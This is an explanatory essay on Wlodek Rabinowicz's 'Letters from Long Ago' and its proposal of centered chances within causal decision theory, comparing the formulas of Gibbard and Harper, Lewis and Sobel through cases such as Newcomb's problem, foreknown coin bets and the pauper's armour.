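# Rabinowicz's "Letters from Long Ago": causal decision theory and centered chances

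## How did causal decision theorists disagree about chance?

*Letters from Long Ago* (2009), by Wlodek Rabinowicz of Lund University, asks which objective probabilities, or chances, an agent should use to work out what an act is worth. The usual answer is the chances at the moment of choice. Rabinowicz argued for "centered" chances, which depend on what happens after the choice as well as before it. His proposal belongs to a debate within causal decision theory, which holds that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. The theory's founders agreed about most practical cases but disagreed about how far facts about the world determine what would happen if the agent acted in a given way.

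### Credence, value and Newcomb's problem

A *world* here is a complete way things might be, past and future included. An agent does not know which world is actual, and so spreads *credence* (degrees of belief from 0 to 1) over the candidates. Worlds and outcomes have a *value* for the agent. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act.

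The meaning of that last "if" is crucial. In probability theory, the conditional probability of O given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. But this measures evidence, which can exist without causal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also be heads, though the first toss has no influence on the second.

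In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent's choice is evidence about what is in a box but has no influence on it. The agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, considered a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If expected values are calculated with probabilities conditional on each choice, one box is worth $900,000 and two boxes are worth $101,000. But the money is already in place, so whatever credence q the agent has that the million is there, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists therefore take both. Their critics reply that people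 who take one box end up richer, and the causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality.

Armendt counted four versions of causal decision theory, by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis, and Sobel, that share one idea. The agent lists the ways the world might be that the act cannot influence, works out the act's value in each, and averages those values, weighted by the agent's credence in each possibility. The versions differ over which possibilities to list and how to value the act in each.

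### If the act were done, what would result?

The earliest version began with a letter that Robert Stalnaker sent to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker suggested replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals, statements of the form "if A were done, O would result". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion and made it public in 1978. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, puts this formula and its successors into a common notation. With P for credence, V for value and A □→ O for the counterfactual, the first is:

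U₁(A) = Σ_O P(A □→ O) · V(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. In Newcomb's problem the choice does not affect the prediction, so the agent's credence that the million would be there if she took one box equals her credence that it would be there if she took both. The expected payoff of taking both is therefore $1,000 higher.

This formula assumes that at every world, each available act has a particular outcome that would result from it, which Gallow calls Counterfactual Determinacy. Chancy acts put this assumption in doubt. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and no world determines how the coin would land. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false at every world, so each gets credence 0. The bet's U₁ value is therefore 0, no worse than that of declining it.

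Whether there is a fact about how an untossed coin would land depends on what makes counterfactuals true. For Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at the nearest world where its antecedent holds. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, allowed worlds to tie for nearness. If a heads-world and a tails-world are equally near, then neither "it would land heads" nor "it would land tails" is true. A defender of the first formula might answer that it is at least true that the coin would land one way or the other, even if it is indeterminate which. Gallow points out that this is not enough. The sum requires one of the two conditionals to be true, and the truth of "one or the other" doesn't supply a number for either.

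### Chance according to Lewis

Lewis avoided the problem by assuming less. Even if nothing settles how the coin would land, something may still settle what its chance of landing heads would be.

Chance in this sense is objective and applies to single cases. A tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year, whatever anyone believes about it. Chance is also relative to a time. *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance* gives the example of an event that may happen two moments from now, whose chance is ½ now and 0.9 a moment later. On Lewis's account, the laws and the history up to a given time together fix the chances at that time. "History-to-chance conditionals" state what the chances are if history so far has gone a certain way. Once an event is past, its chance is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, says that this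 asymmetry between a chancy future and a settled past has some claim to be a platitude.

It follows that two worlds with the same laws and the same history up to noon have the same chances at noon, even if a coin tossed at noon lands heads in one and tails in the other. These are the *ordinary* chances, and at the moment of choice they do not depend on how things actually turn out.

Lewis was less sure about what makes the history-to-chance conditionals true. His wider programme was to show that everything about a world depends on its pattern of local, particular facts. If actual frequencies throughout the world made the conditionals true, the programme would be safe. But any such pattern of frequencies would have some chance of not coming about, and Lewis feared that objective chance was the "one big bad bug" in the programme. Decision theorists can mostly leave the question open, because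 the conditionals and the history up to the choice are enough to fix the chances, whatever makes the conditionals true.

Chance is useful to someone making a decision because it bears on credence. Lewis illustrated this with a questionnaire about a coin due to be tossed at noon. If you are certain that its chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. Your credence should stay there even if you learn that the coin came up heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, provided you remain certain that the chance this time is 50%, because past tosses bear on this one only as evidence about its chance. If you are unsure of the chance, your credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. For example, credences of 27%, 22% and 51% that the chance is 50%, 35% and 80% respectively give a credence in heads of 62%.

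In the remaining case, it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness has told you that the coin fell heads. You are as sure as before that the chance of heads was 50% just before noon. Lewis says your credence in heads should still be close to 100%.

Lewis gathered these answers into a rule, the Principal Principle. Let P₀ be any reasonable initial credence function, the one an agent would have before any evidence came in. Let X be the proposition that the chance of B at time t is x, and let E be any further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at t. Then:

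P₀(B | X and E) = x

Evidence is admissible if it bears on B only through B's chance. Lewis later suggested that information about earlier times and about the laws is always admissible. The witness's report is *inadmissible* because it bears on the outcome directly. People do not ordinarily have inadmissible evidence before a toss, but someone with foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by the future event it is about, would have it.

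### Lewis's formula and Sobel's

Lewis's version of causal decision theory replaces outcomes with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the available acts. The formula is:

U₂(A) = Σ_K P(K) · V(AK)

V(AK) is the value of doing A if K is true. Lewis took each K to be a conjunction of counterfactuals, one for each act, about what the chances would be if that act were done. The formula therefore requires a fact at each world about what the chances would be, but no fact about which outcome would result.

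A coin from Armendt's paper illustrates U₂. The agent knows that the coin is biased two to one, but not in which direction, and gives each direction credence ½. Suppose a bet on the coin gains $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If the chance of heads is ⅔, the bet is worth ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $1 = $1. If the chance is ⅓, it is worth ⅓ × $2 − ⅔ × $1 = $0. U₂ is the average of these two values weighted by credence, which is 50 cents. U₂ also handles the $100 bet that was a counterexample to the first formula, since it values that bet at −$99.50 with a fair coin.

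Brian Skyrms used the same formula but described the K's as full specifications of the factors outside the agent's influence, because he wanted to avoid relying on unanalysed counterfactuals. Lewis accepted, "not without misgivings", that dependency hypotheses are bundles of chance counterfactuals. Gallow thinks Lewis's misgivings were that even the chances may not always be determinate. If the act is "toss some coin or other", and the coins within reach have different biases, there may be no single chance of heads that the toss would have.

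Jordan Howard Sobel's version, which James Joyce later took up in a general form, can do without that assumption too. It starts from an *imaging function*, a rule that takes a world W and an act A and gives the probability of each world that might result if A were done at W. Write W^A for the probabilities that the rule assigns. Since A is done in every world that might result, W^A(A) = 1. Sobel read W^A(C) = x as saying that if A were done then C might be the case, "might with a chance of *x*". Applying the rule at every world, and weighting by credence, gives the agent's credences *imaged* on A:

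P^A(C) = Σ_W P(W) · W^A(C)

The worth of the act is the average value of worlds by these revised credences:

U₃(A) = Σ_W P^A(W) · V(W)

Imaging differs from conditionalizing, the ordinary way of revising credences on new evidence. In a small example of Lewis's, three worlds have credence ⅓ each. A is true at the first and second and false at the third, and the second is the nearest A-world to the third. Conditionalizing on A discards the third world and scales up the other two equally, to ½ each. Imaging on A moves the third world's credence to the second, which leaves ⅓ on the first and puts ⅔ on the second. Lewis thought conditionalizing was the right response to learning that A is true. Imaging is suited to working out what would be so if A were true.

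Changing the order of summation in U₃ gives the form in which Rabinowicz later put the issue:

U₃(A) = Σ_W P(W) · [Σ_W′ W^A(W′) · V(W′)]

The bracketed term is the *utility of A at the world W*, the average value of A's possible outcomes there, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by the agent's credence in each world. Ordinary chances are the obvious candidate for the probabilities inside the bracket, but the formula doesn't require them.

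Joyce sets limits on P^A(C), the probability of C after imaging on A, rather than always equating it with the expected chance of C. P^A(C) must be at least the agent's expectation of the chance C would have if A were done, and at most 1 minus the agent's expectation of the chance not-C would have. When there is always a fact about what the chances would be, the two limits coincide, and P^A(C) equals the expected chance.

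Sobel's own account of the conditional behind his formula is harder to accept. Where no chance is involved, he required that a result either already be the case and remain so if A were done, or be a causal consequence of A. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that the results in Sobel's formula are entire worlds, and that a world with its whole past is hardly a consequence of one act. The causal requirement has no effect unless it rules out some worlds, and if it does, the credences in the conditionals can add up to less than 1, which moves the act's expected utility towards zero. The imaging formula avoids this difficulty because it redistributes each world's credence without losing any.

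### Where the formulas agree, and where Lewis's gives out

In ordinary cases the choice of formula makes no difference, and Gallow states the conditions under which the formulas agree. U₁ and U₂ agree when each world settles which outcome each act would lead to, and when an outcome consists of an act and a state of the world and covers everything the agent cares about. U₂ and U₃ agree when there is always a fact about what the chances would be, the imaging function matches those chances, the agent obeys the Principal Principle and has no inadmissible evidence, and the dependency hypotheses are themselves admissible.

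The condition about evidence is needed because Lewis's V(AK) is an average over the worlds in which A and K are both true, weighted by the agent's conditional credence in each. The chances that K specifies affect this average only because the Principal Principle makes those credences match them. If the agent has a reliable report of how the coin will land, the credences no longer match the chances. U₂ then reflects the report, while U₃ reflects the chances within each world if the imaging function gives ordinary chances.

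The abstract of Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) suggests that the rival causal decision theories "have more in common than meets the eye", and Sobel wrote in 1986 that his theory was not very different from Lewis's. But Rabinowicz had already compared the two in *Two Causal Decision Theories* (1982) and given a counterexample to Lewis's version. Daniel Listwa restated the result in *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018). According to its abstract, Lewis's proposal applies to a narrower set of decision problems than Sobel's.

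A schematic case shows how such a gap can arise. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. At the actual world she leaves it alone and a lamp stays dark, but if she pressed it, a bell would ring. At the world where she presses it and the bell rings, the lamp would have been lit if she had left the button alone. Suppose the same is true at every world where she presses. Then the dependency hypothesis K that is true at the actual world, "bell if pressed, dark if not", is false at every world where she presses. V(AK) is an average over worlds where she presses and K holds, and there are no such worlds, so Lewis's formula gives no value for pressing. Sobel's formula does give one, the value of the bell-ringing world, because that is the world that would result if she pressed.

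Listwa called structures of this kind counterfactual asymmetries, and argued with a new counterexample that they defeat Lewis's formula in more cases than Rabinowicz had recognised. He also thought that Lewis's formula, because it conditionalizes, shares evidential decision theory's picture of deliberation, in which the agent is someone producing evidence, whereas imaging captures supposing that one does something and asking what would follow. The counterexamples may not support that conclusion. They show that Lewis's hypotheses sometimes fail to stay the same across the agent's options, so his theory doesn't cover every case, but someone could try to fix this without accepting Listwa's view of deliberation. Still, Listwa's result gave Rabinowicz a reason to work within Sobel's framework.

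Rabinowicz (2010) recalls in *In memoriam*, his obituary of Sobel, that the two men began a long correspondence about causal decision theory in the early 1980s and became lifelong friends. Sobel taught at the University of Toronto until 1995 and, from 1999, visited the philosophy department in Uppsala every spring term. When he turned 80 in 2009, the department gave him a volume of essays, *Logic, Ethics, and All That Jazz*. Rabinowicz still regarded Sobel's version of causal decision theory as unsurpassed, on a par with those of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

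*Letters from Long Ago* was Rabinowicz's contribution to that volume, and it continues the 1982 comparison of Lewis's formula with Sobel's. It still calculates an act's utility at each world and then averages those utilities by credence, but it reopens the question of which chances to use in the first step. The letters were written in the past and report events that are still to come, so they are inadmissible evidence. The agreement between Lewis's formula and Sobel's had assumed that there was no such evidence.

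## Why does a letter about the future make trouble for ordinary chances?

A letter that arrives before its reader chooses is part of the history up to her choice, and Lewis ordinarily counted such history as admissible evidence. He made an exception for cases where the writer somehow knew what was to come. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes a summary by the philosopher Ned Hall, who mentions time travellers, seers and circular spacetimes as ways news of the future could reach the past. A reliable letter announcing tails would therefore leave the chance of heads at 50% but bring the reader's credence in heads close to 0, where a witness's report would bring it after the toss.

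How the writer learned about the future hardly matters. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines an oracle whose reports about the future are generally accurate, and who might be a time traveller, a fortune teller or a crystal ball. The problem can arise even if nobody has real foreknowledge, as long as the reader has good reason to think that the writer had it.

### The pauper's armour

Gallow notes that the following case, or a close variant of it, appears in *Letters from Long Ago* and in work by Lewis, Price and Reuben Stern. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. His chance of surviving is 10% without armour and 90% with it, but armour would cost him his life's savings. Before he decides, a source he trusts tells him that he will survive. In Gallow's version the source is the oracle, but it could equally be a letter. Gallow assigns surviving a value of 11 if the pauper keeps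 his savings and 10 if he has spent them, and dying a value of 1 and 0 respectively.

Suppose the pauper works out the utility of each act at each world from the ordinary chances. Buying armour is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and going without is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. These figures are the same at every world he considers possible, so he should buy the armour, as he should have before the news came.

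Lewis's formula ranks the acts in the opposite order if the pauper takes the news into account. It values each act by his credences given that he does it and that the chances are as described. He is certain that he will survive, so buying is worth 10 and going without is worth 11. The formula of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper uses his credences in "if I bought armour, I would survive" and "if I went without, I would survive". The news settles only the conditional about the act he actually performs. The formula gives no definite ranking until his credence in the other conditional is fixed.

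The right advice isn't obvious. The pauper knows that he will survive, so armour seems a waste of money, but if he buys it and survives, it may well be what saved him. Rabinowicz considered his theory "philosophically more satisfactory than the extant proposals", but expected it to change practical advice only in some peculiar cases. A peculiar case in which the right advice is clear helps to show what is wrong with ordinary chances.

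### A bet you know you will lose

Gallow describes a case called Foreknown Loss. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin. It costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, so you either gain $100 or lose $50. Before you decide, an oracle you trust completely tells you that the coin will land tails. Your bet has no influence on the coin, so you should clearly decline.

With ordinary chances, the calculation starts with the utility of betting at each world. The coin has a 50% chance of heads, so betting is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × (−$50) = $25. This is true even at worlds where the coin lands tails, because ordinary chances don't depend on how the toss turns out.

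The second step averages these utilities by credence, and the oracle's report changes only the credences. Suppose that you start out equally unsure about the coin and about whether you will bet, and that the report leaves your credence about betting where it was:

| Coin | Your choice | Credence before the report | Credence after it | Utility of betting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Bet | ¼ | 0 | $25 |
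| Heads | Decline | ¼ | 0 | $25 |
| Tails | Bet | ¼ | ½ | $25 |
| Tails | Decline | ¼ | ½ | $25 |

The expected utility of betting is $25 both before and after the report, because each column of credences adds up to 1 and every credence is multiplied by the same $25. If h is your credence in heads, the sum is h × $25 + (1 − h) × $25, and h cancels out. Declining is worth $0, so according to the theory, you should bet. The same would be true at any price below $75, even though you know you will get nothing back.

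In ordinary life, the mistake doesn't change the result. Without the report, your credence in heads is ½, so if you skipped the chances and averaged what the bet pays at heads-worlds and tails-worlds, you would again get ½ × $100 + ½ × (−$50) = $25. The uncertainty about the coin can enter through the chances within each world or through your credences across worlds, and the result is the same as long as the two match. The report makes them differ, and only your credences reflect what you know.

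Gallow reports that Sobel and Rabinowicz both noticed that ordinary chances violate a condition called Strong Centering in decisions like this one. The condition is that if you perform an act at a world, your performing it there is certain to result in that very world. At the world where you bet and the coin lands tails, you lose $50. But the calculation gives betting a value of $25 at that world, as if the losing bet still had an even chance of winning.

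The other formulas correctly advise against the bet. Lewis's averages over worlds where you bet and the coin is fair, and after the report you give credence only to those where it lands tails. Betting is therefore worth −$50. The Gibbard–Harper formula gives the same figure if the coin would land the same way whether or not you bet, which is a natural assumption since the bet doesn't affect the coin. If instead nothing settles how the coin would have landed at worlds where you decline, then "If I bet, I would lose" is true only at the worlds where you bet. With a credence of ½ that you will bet, the formula values betting at −$25, which is the wrong amount but still enough to make you decline. The recommendation to bet therefore comes from combining Sobel's formula with ordinary chances.

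### Price's argument against Lewis

Lewis's formula handles the coin bet, but Lewis himself was not confident that this settled the matter. When he compared his theory with Sobel's in 1981, he remarked that Sobel's reservations concerned only an agent who thinks she may have foreknowledge of how a chance process will turn out. He set such cases aside, saying that he had no firm views about them and thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Price printed some of the 1982 correspondence between Lewis and Rabinowicz with an earlier version of his paper, and he quotes a letter in which Lewis found it "completely unclear what conduct would be rational". Lewis wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct depends on something that is missing in these cases.

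Price thinks that Lewis couldn't stop there, because he had already said what such an agent should believe. Suppose God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully adds that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet on it, and about half the time otherwise. If you go by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. If you go by Satan's figures, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Lewis called it an "obvious blunder" to keep a credence of ½ given such evidence, so Lewis should prefer tails.

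Price then lets you decline the bet. Satan's figure of 99% is now only your credence in tails *given that you bet*. Lewis insisted on using unconditional credences in dependency hypotheses, because conditional ones would turn his theory into evidential decision theory. Price at first simplifies by taking the hypotheses to be "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". He argues that the only unconditional credence available for each is 50%, so Lewis's theory recommends heads. Lewis would then have to choose tails when betting is compulsory and heads when it is optional, even though no sensible person would decline a free bet.

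This argument is weaker than it looks, because you have another unconditional credence in tails. If b is your credence that you will bet, your credence in tails should be 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b). Tails is the better bet when this exceeds ⅔, which it does if b is above about 34%. Price says that a rational agent will obviously choose to bet. If you expect to bet, b is close to 1, and the theory recommends tails in both versions.

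A harder problem appears when Price drops the simplification and uses Lewis's own dependency hypotheses, which concern chances. The coin is fair whatever you do, so you give credence to only one hypothesis, and an act's worth is its value given that the coin is fair. Lewis could calculate that value using the chances, but then he would be ignoring Satan's evidence. He could instead use your credences conditional on the act, but then the act's value would depend partly on what the act is evidence for, a dependence he had designed his theory to exclude.

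In another of Price's games, an opaque box will hold $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may take only that box or also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails in 99% of the cases where people take one box, and heads in 99% of the cases where they take both. Given your conditional credences, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Lewis's formula therefore ranks taking one box higher if it uses these credences. Yet your choice has no apparent influence on the coin, and the second box adds $1,000 however the coin lands.

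Price accepts one-boxing, both here and in Newcomb's problem. He suggests that we understand causation through the evidential judgements of someone deciding what to do, in which case the one-boxer does influence the coin. Price and Liu later argued that causal decision theory need not treat causal relations as objective. A causal decision theorist can resist Price's conclusion, because Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence is about what to believe. You can believe that if you take one box, the coin will probably land tails, without believing that taking one box makes it land tails. But Price's argument counts heavily against Lewis's formula. The formula reflects foreknowledge only through credences conditional on acts, so it also includes the evidence that the act itself provides. Sobel's formula excludes that evidence, but if it uses ordinary chances, it excludes the foreknowledge too.

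### Could the letter change the chance?

Some philosophers would keep ordinary chances in the formula and deny that the coin is still fair. Gallow attributes this view to Hall, Christopher Meacham and Jack Spencer. They say that, to the extent you take the oracle's report to be knowledge, you should think the chance of tails is above 50%. If the chance is 100%, betting is worth −$50 at every world you still consider possible, so you should decline according to the theory.

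Price explains that Hall reaches this view by comparing chance to an expert who is extremely good at judging how evidence bears on a question, but who doesn't necessarily know a great deal. Credence should match the chance *given all your evidence*, and no evidence is inadmissible. Price points out that conditional chances alone aren't enough, because someone could insist that the real chance of a fair coin landing tails is 50% whatever a crystal ball reveals. Hall's proposal succeeds because he makes responsiveness to such evidence part of what chance is.

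A drawback of centered chances is that they are less physical than ordinary chances. Two identical coins tossed in the same way could have different chances of landing tails because a trustworthy letter mentioned one but not the other. Lewis's notion of chance avoids this, but he has to allow exceptions to the Principal Principle.

Hall's view also makes it harder to say that the agent has no influence on the coin. In the two-box game, the chance of tails given Satan's evidence is much higher if you take one box than if you take both. Price argues that if causing something is tied to raising its chance, then taking one box helps to cause tails. A causal decision theorist who adopts Hall's notion of chance must either accept this or weaken the connection between causation and chance.

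The pauper's case raises a further difficulty. If the report makes his chance of survival 100% whether or not he buys armour, going without is worth 11 and buying is worth 10, so he should save his money. This treats armour as having no more effect on his survival than a bet has on how a coin lands. A defender could reply that without armour he might die, and then there would be no true report of his survival to raise the chance. But that reply depends on whether the report would still exist if he chose differently, which the shifted chance doesn't settle.

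Spencer goes further, arguing in *No Crystal Balls* (2018) that the present cannot contain information about parts of the future that are still undetermined. If that is right, credence can follow expected present chance, with no exception for inadmissible evidence, and nobody could know from a letter that a coin will land tails while it still has a 50% chance of landing heads. According to Gallow, Spencer wanted to rescue causal decision theory from cases that he regarded as counterexamples.

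Even if such letters are impossible, a reasonable person could believe that she had one. Suppose a series of letters has correctly predicted a hundred tosses, and the next letter says tails. On Spencer's view, she can still sensibly doubt that the coin is fair. If she has a credence of 99% that tails is already certain and 1% that its chance is 50%, the expected utility of the bet is 0.99 × (−$50) + 0.01 × $25 = −$49.25, and she declines. Her credences now matter because they are about which chances hold, and the utility of betting depends on those chances.

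This works only if she stops believing the coin is fair, however well she has tested it. That requirement is strange, because a witness's report after the toss would give her no reason to doubt that the chance had been 50%, and it isn't clear why the same news should give her one just because it arrived earlier.

Gallow therefore keeps the coin fair and instead rejects the assumption that the probability of winning if you were to bet is the chance of winning conditional on betting. Rabinowicz had also left the ordinary chances unchanged and looked for other probabilities to put in the formula.

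## What are centered chances, and what do they change?

Rabinowicz kept the two steps of Sobel's calculation. Take a world W and an act A, and write c_W(W′ | A) for the centered chance, at W, that W′ would result if the agent did A. These chances take the place of the imaging probabilities in the utility of A at W:

u(A, W) = Σ_W′ c_W(W′ | A) · V(W′)

The second step, which averages these utilities by credence, is the same as Sobel's. A centered chance, unlike an ordinary chance, can depend on what happens after the choice, so two worlds that match exactly until the agent acts can have different centered chances when she acts.

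### An improbable disaster

*Letters from Long Ago* illustrates the difference with an act that turns out badly because of an event that was very unlikely at the time of choice. Suppose, for example, that a driver can take a mountain road. There is a 99% chance that it would save her time, which is worth 10 to her, and a 1% chance that a rockfall would wreck her car, which is worth −100. She takes the road, and a rockfall wrecks her car.

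With ordinary chances, the utility of taking the road at this world is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. It would have been the same if she had got through. With centered chances, the chance of the rockfall given that she takes the road is 1, because the rocks did fall, so the utility is −100. At a world where she takes the road and gets through, the utility is 10.

Rabinowicz stresses that the negative figure is the act's utility at the actual world, not its expected utility. The driver didn't know which world she was in. Supposing that she takes the road, she should be 99% confident of getting through, so the expected utility is again 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. Her decision may therefore have been good even though it did her great harm.

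A defender of ordinary chances could reply that the value of the world already reflects the wreck, so the utility of the act needn't reflect it too. But under causal decision theory, an act's worth depends on what it would bring about, and Gallow describes the theory's expected utility as an expectation of how desirable that would be. At the world where the rocks fall, taking the road brings about a wreck, not a mixture of outcomes in which the wreck counts for 1%. Centered chances therefore fit the theory's account of what makes an act worth doing.

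### Strong Centering and Lewis's objection to it

The rockfall example is an instance of Strong Centering. In the notation for imaging functions, the condition is:

If A is true at W, then W^A(W) = 1.

Gallow traces the idea to Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals. Lewis ranked worlds by how similar they are to a given world W, and no other world is as similar to W as W itself. If A is true at W, then the nearest world where A is true is W, and whatever else is true at W would be true if A were. So "A and C" entails "if A were true, C would be true", a principle called conjunction conditionalization. For example, if you bet and the coin lands tails, then the coin would land tails if you were to bet.

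Yet Lewis rejected Strong Centering in his decision theory, in a 1986 postscript. Gallow finds his motive unclear, but Lewis did say that accepting the condition would mean giving up his formulation in terms of dependency hypotheses. The case of the pauper who must decide whether to buy armour shows why. At a world where he doesn't buy it, the true dependency hypothesis includes the claim that if he bought armour, he would have a 90% chance of surviving. But under Strong Centering, he is certain to survive at some of the worlds where he buys it and certain to die at the others, so the 90% hypothesis is true at none of them. As in the case of the button and the lamp, Lewis's formula therefore does not assign a value to buying.

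This gap gives Lewis a reason to reject Strong Centering only if he has an independent reason to prefer his own formula. Gallow could not find one in Lewis's 1981 paper, much of which argues that the differences between the formulas hardly matter. Someone who starts from Sobel's formula, as Rabinowicz did, can accept Strong Centering without giving anything up.

However, Lewis was not contradicting his own theory of counterfactuals. At the world where you bet and lose, "if you bet, you would lose" is true. "If you bet, your chance of winning would be 50%" is also true there, because you do bet and the chance is 50%. Both statements are true on his theory, but the theory doesn't determine which of them should fix the utility of betting. That depends on what an act's utility at a world is supposed to measure.

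### Why the definition is difficult

Rabinowicz conceded that a precise definition of centered chances "is not easy to frame", though he thought the concept could be made intuitively clear. An obvious first attempt shows some of the difficulty. It defines the centered chance of an outcome as its ordinary chance given both A and F, where F is a full description of what happens at W after the choice.

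This works well at worlds where the agent does A. The history of W, the act and everything that follows leave W as the only possibility, so its centered chance is 1 and Strong Centering holds. But suppose the driver takes the valley road instead and arrives late. F now includes her late arrival by that road, which is incompatible with her taking the mountain road. The ordinary chance of F given that she takes the mountain road is zero, so the centered chance is undefined.

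The natural repair is to remove from F whatever depends on the agent's choice. The rocks presumably fall or stay put whichever road she takes, so the rockfall can remain in F, but her arrival time must be removed. The pauper's case is harder. If he goes without armour and dies, his death can't remain in F, or it would follow that armour could not have saved him. If he goes without armour and survives, his survival should presumably be removed too, because he might have had a different fight in armour. We can sort events this way only if we already know which of them the act influences. A definition that took causal influence for granted would be no clearer than the notion of influence it relied on.

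The abstract of *Letters from Long Ago* gives an example of an act that the agent performs, and states generally that centered chances depend on events after the choice. It doesn't specify which events to hold fixed at worlds where she does something else. Strong Centering doesn't settle this, since it applies only where the agent does the act. According to Gallow, none of the earlier causal decision theorists, including Rabinowicz, explicitly discussed a further requirement to hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence. So it isn't safe to attribute that requirement to Rabinowicz.

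### Why the advice rarely changes

The uncertainty about scope makes no difference in ordinary decisions. Take the bet on a fair coin that gains $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and suppose that no letter or oracle has given you news of the toss. You are equally unsure how the coin will land and whether you will bet. The utility of betting at each kind of world is then:

| Coin | Your choice | Credence | Ordinary chances | Strong Centering only | Toss held fixed at every world |
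|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Bet | ¼ | $25 | $100 | $100 |
| Heads | Decline | ¼ | $25 | $25 | $100 |
| Tails | Bet | ¼ | $25 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Tails | Decline | ¼ | $25 | $25 | −$50 |
| **Expected utility of betting** | | | **$25** | **$25** | **$25** |

The utilities at particular worlds differ by as much as $75, but the averages are the same. Nor does the result depend on how likely you are to bet. Let b be your credence that you will. If only Strong Centering applies, the expected utility of betting is

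b × (½ × $100 − ½ × $50) + (1 − b) × $25

The first bracket also comes to $25, so b drops out.

The same reasoning covers any act, as long as the agent's credences follow the Principal Principle. Group together the worlds that share a hypothesis K about the ordinary chances, and let u_K be the utility that A has at those worlds on ordinary chances. At the worlds in the group where the agent does not do A, Strong Centering leaves the utility at u_K. At the worlds where she does A, the utility is just the value of the world, and the average of those values, weighted by her credences, is V(AK). The group therefore contributes this much to the expected utility of A:

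P(A and K) · V(AK) + P(not-A and K) · u_K

If her credences match the chances, V(AK) equals u_K, and the sum is P(K) · u_K. Using ordinary chances or Lewis's formula gives the same contribution. The three theories can disagree only if V(AK) and u_K differ, which can happen when a trustworthy letter arrives.

So Rabinowicz could revise the utility of nearly every chancy act at nearly every world and still expect little change in practical advice. This also limits how much ordinary cases can support his view, since people's judgements about everyday gambles fit ordinary chances just as well. The argument for centering must rest either on foreknowledge or on the idea that an act's utility at a world should reflect what the act does there.

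### Do ordinary chances measure what an act can do?

Richard Bradley defends a serious competitor to that idea in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, a principle he calls Choice from Chance. Suppose two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one good and one bad, and you know the chance of each outcome given each act. You should choose the act with the higher chance of the good outcome. For example, you can bet $5 that next month's rainfall will exceed 5 mm, or bet $5 that it won't, and either bet pays $10 if you are right. If the chance that it will exceed 5 mm is above one half, you should bet that it will.

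Bradley argues that, given weak assumptions about rational preference, this principle implies a version of Lewis's Principal Principle but is not implied by it. It also implies stochastic dominance, a standard rule for choices with more than two outcomes. The rule favours one act over another if, for every possible consequence, the first act has a higher chance of producing something at least as good. Bradley says Choice from Chance is appealing because the chance of an outcome given an act measures how effective the act is in bringing that outcome about.

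If he is right, ordinary chances look like the right weights for calculating an act's utility. Suppose the chance of heavy rain is 60%. Betting on rain is then worth 0.6 × $5 − 0.4 × $5 = $1, and betting against it is worth −$1. If the month turns out dry, the first bet loses, and with centered chances its utility at that world is −$5. This seems to leave out the fact that betting on rain was still the more effective way of trying to win $5.

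Rabinowicz's theory can accommodate most of this. Without foreknowledge, its expected utilities for the two bets are also $1 and −$1, so it gives the advice that Choice from Chance requires. But it can't accept Bradley's explanation if "effective" is supposed to describe what the act achieves at a particular world. A bet can lose despite having a strong tendency to win, in which case ordinary chance measures the tendency and centered chance reflects the loss. An agent deciding without foreknowledge needs to know about tendencies, but on Rabinowicz's view they can influence her decision through her credences.

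Bradley's argument doesn't clearly favor ordinary chances when a letter arrives, either. He says that it is rational to be guided by chances only if they reflect at least as much information as the agent has. He also holds that nobody should be certain of something while giving any credence to its present chance being below 1. He thinks that if crystal balls gave people direct access to the future, we would have to accept that present chances are sensitive to future facts. His view is therefore close to that of the philosophers who deny that a coin is still fair once an oracle has announced tails. For Bradley, chance itself depends on later events only if someone can have direct access to them, whereas Rabinowicz leaves ordinary chance unchanged and introduces a separate quantity that depends on later events whether or not anyone knows the future.

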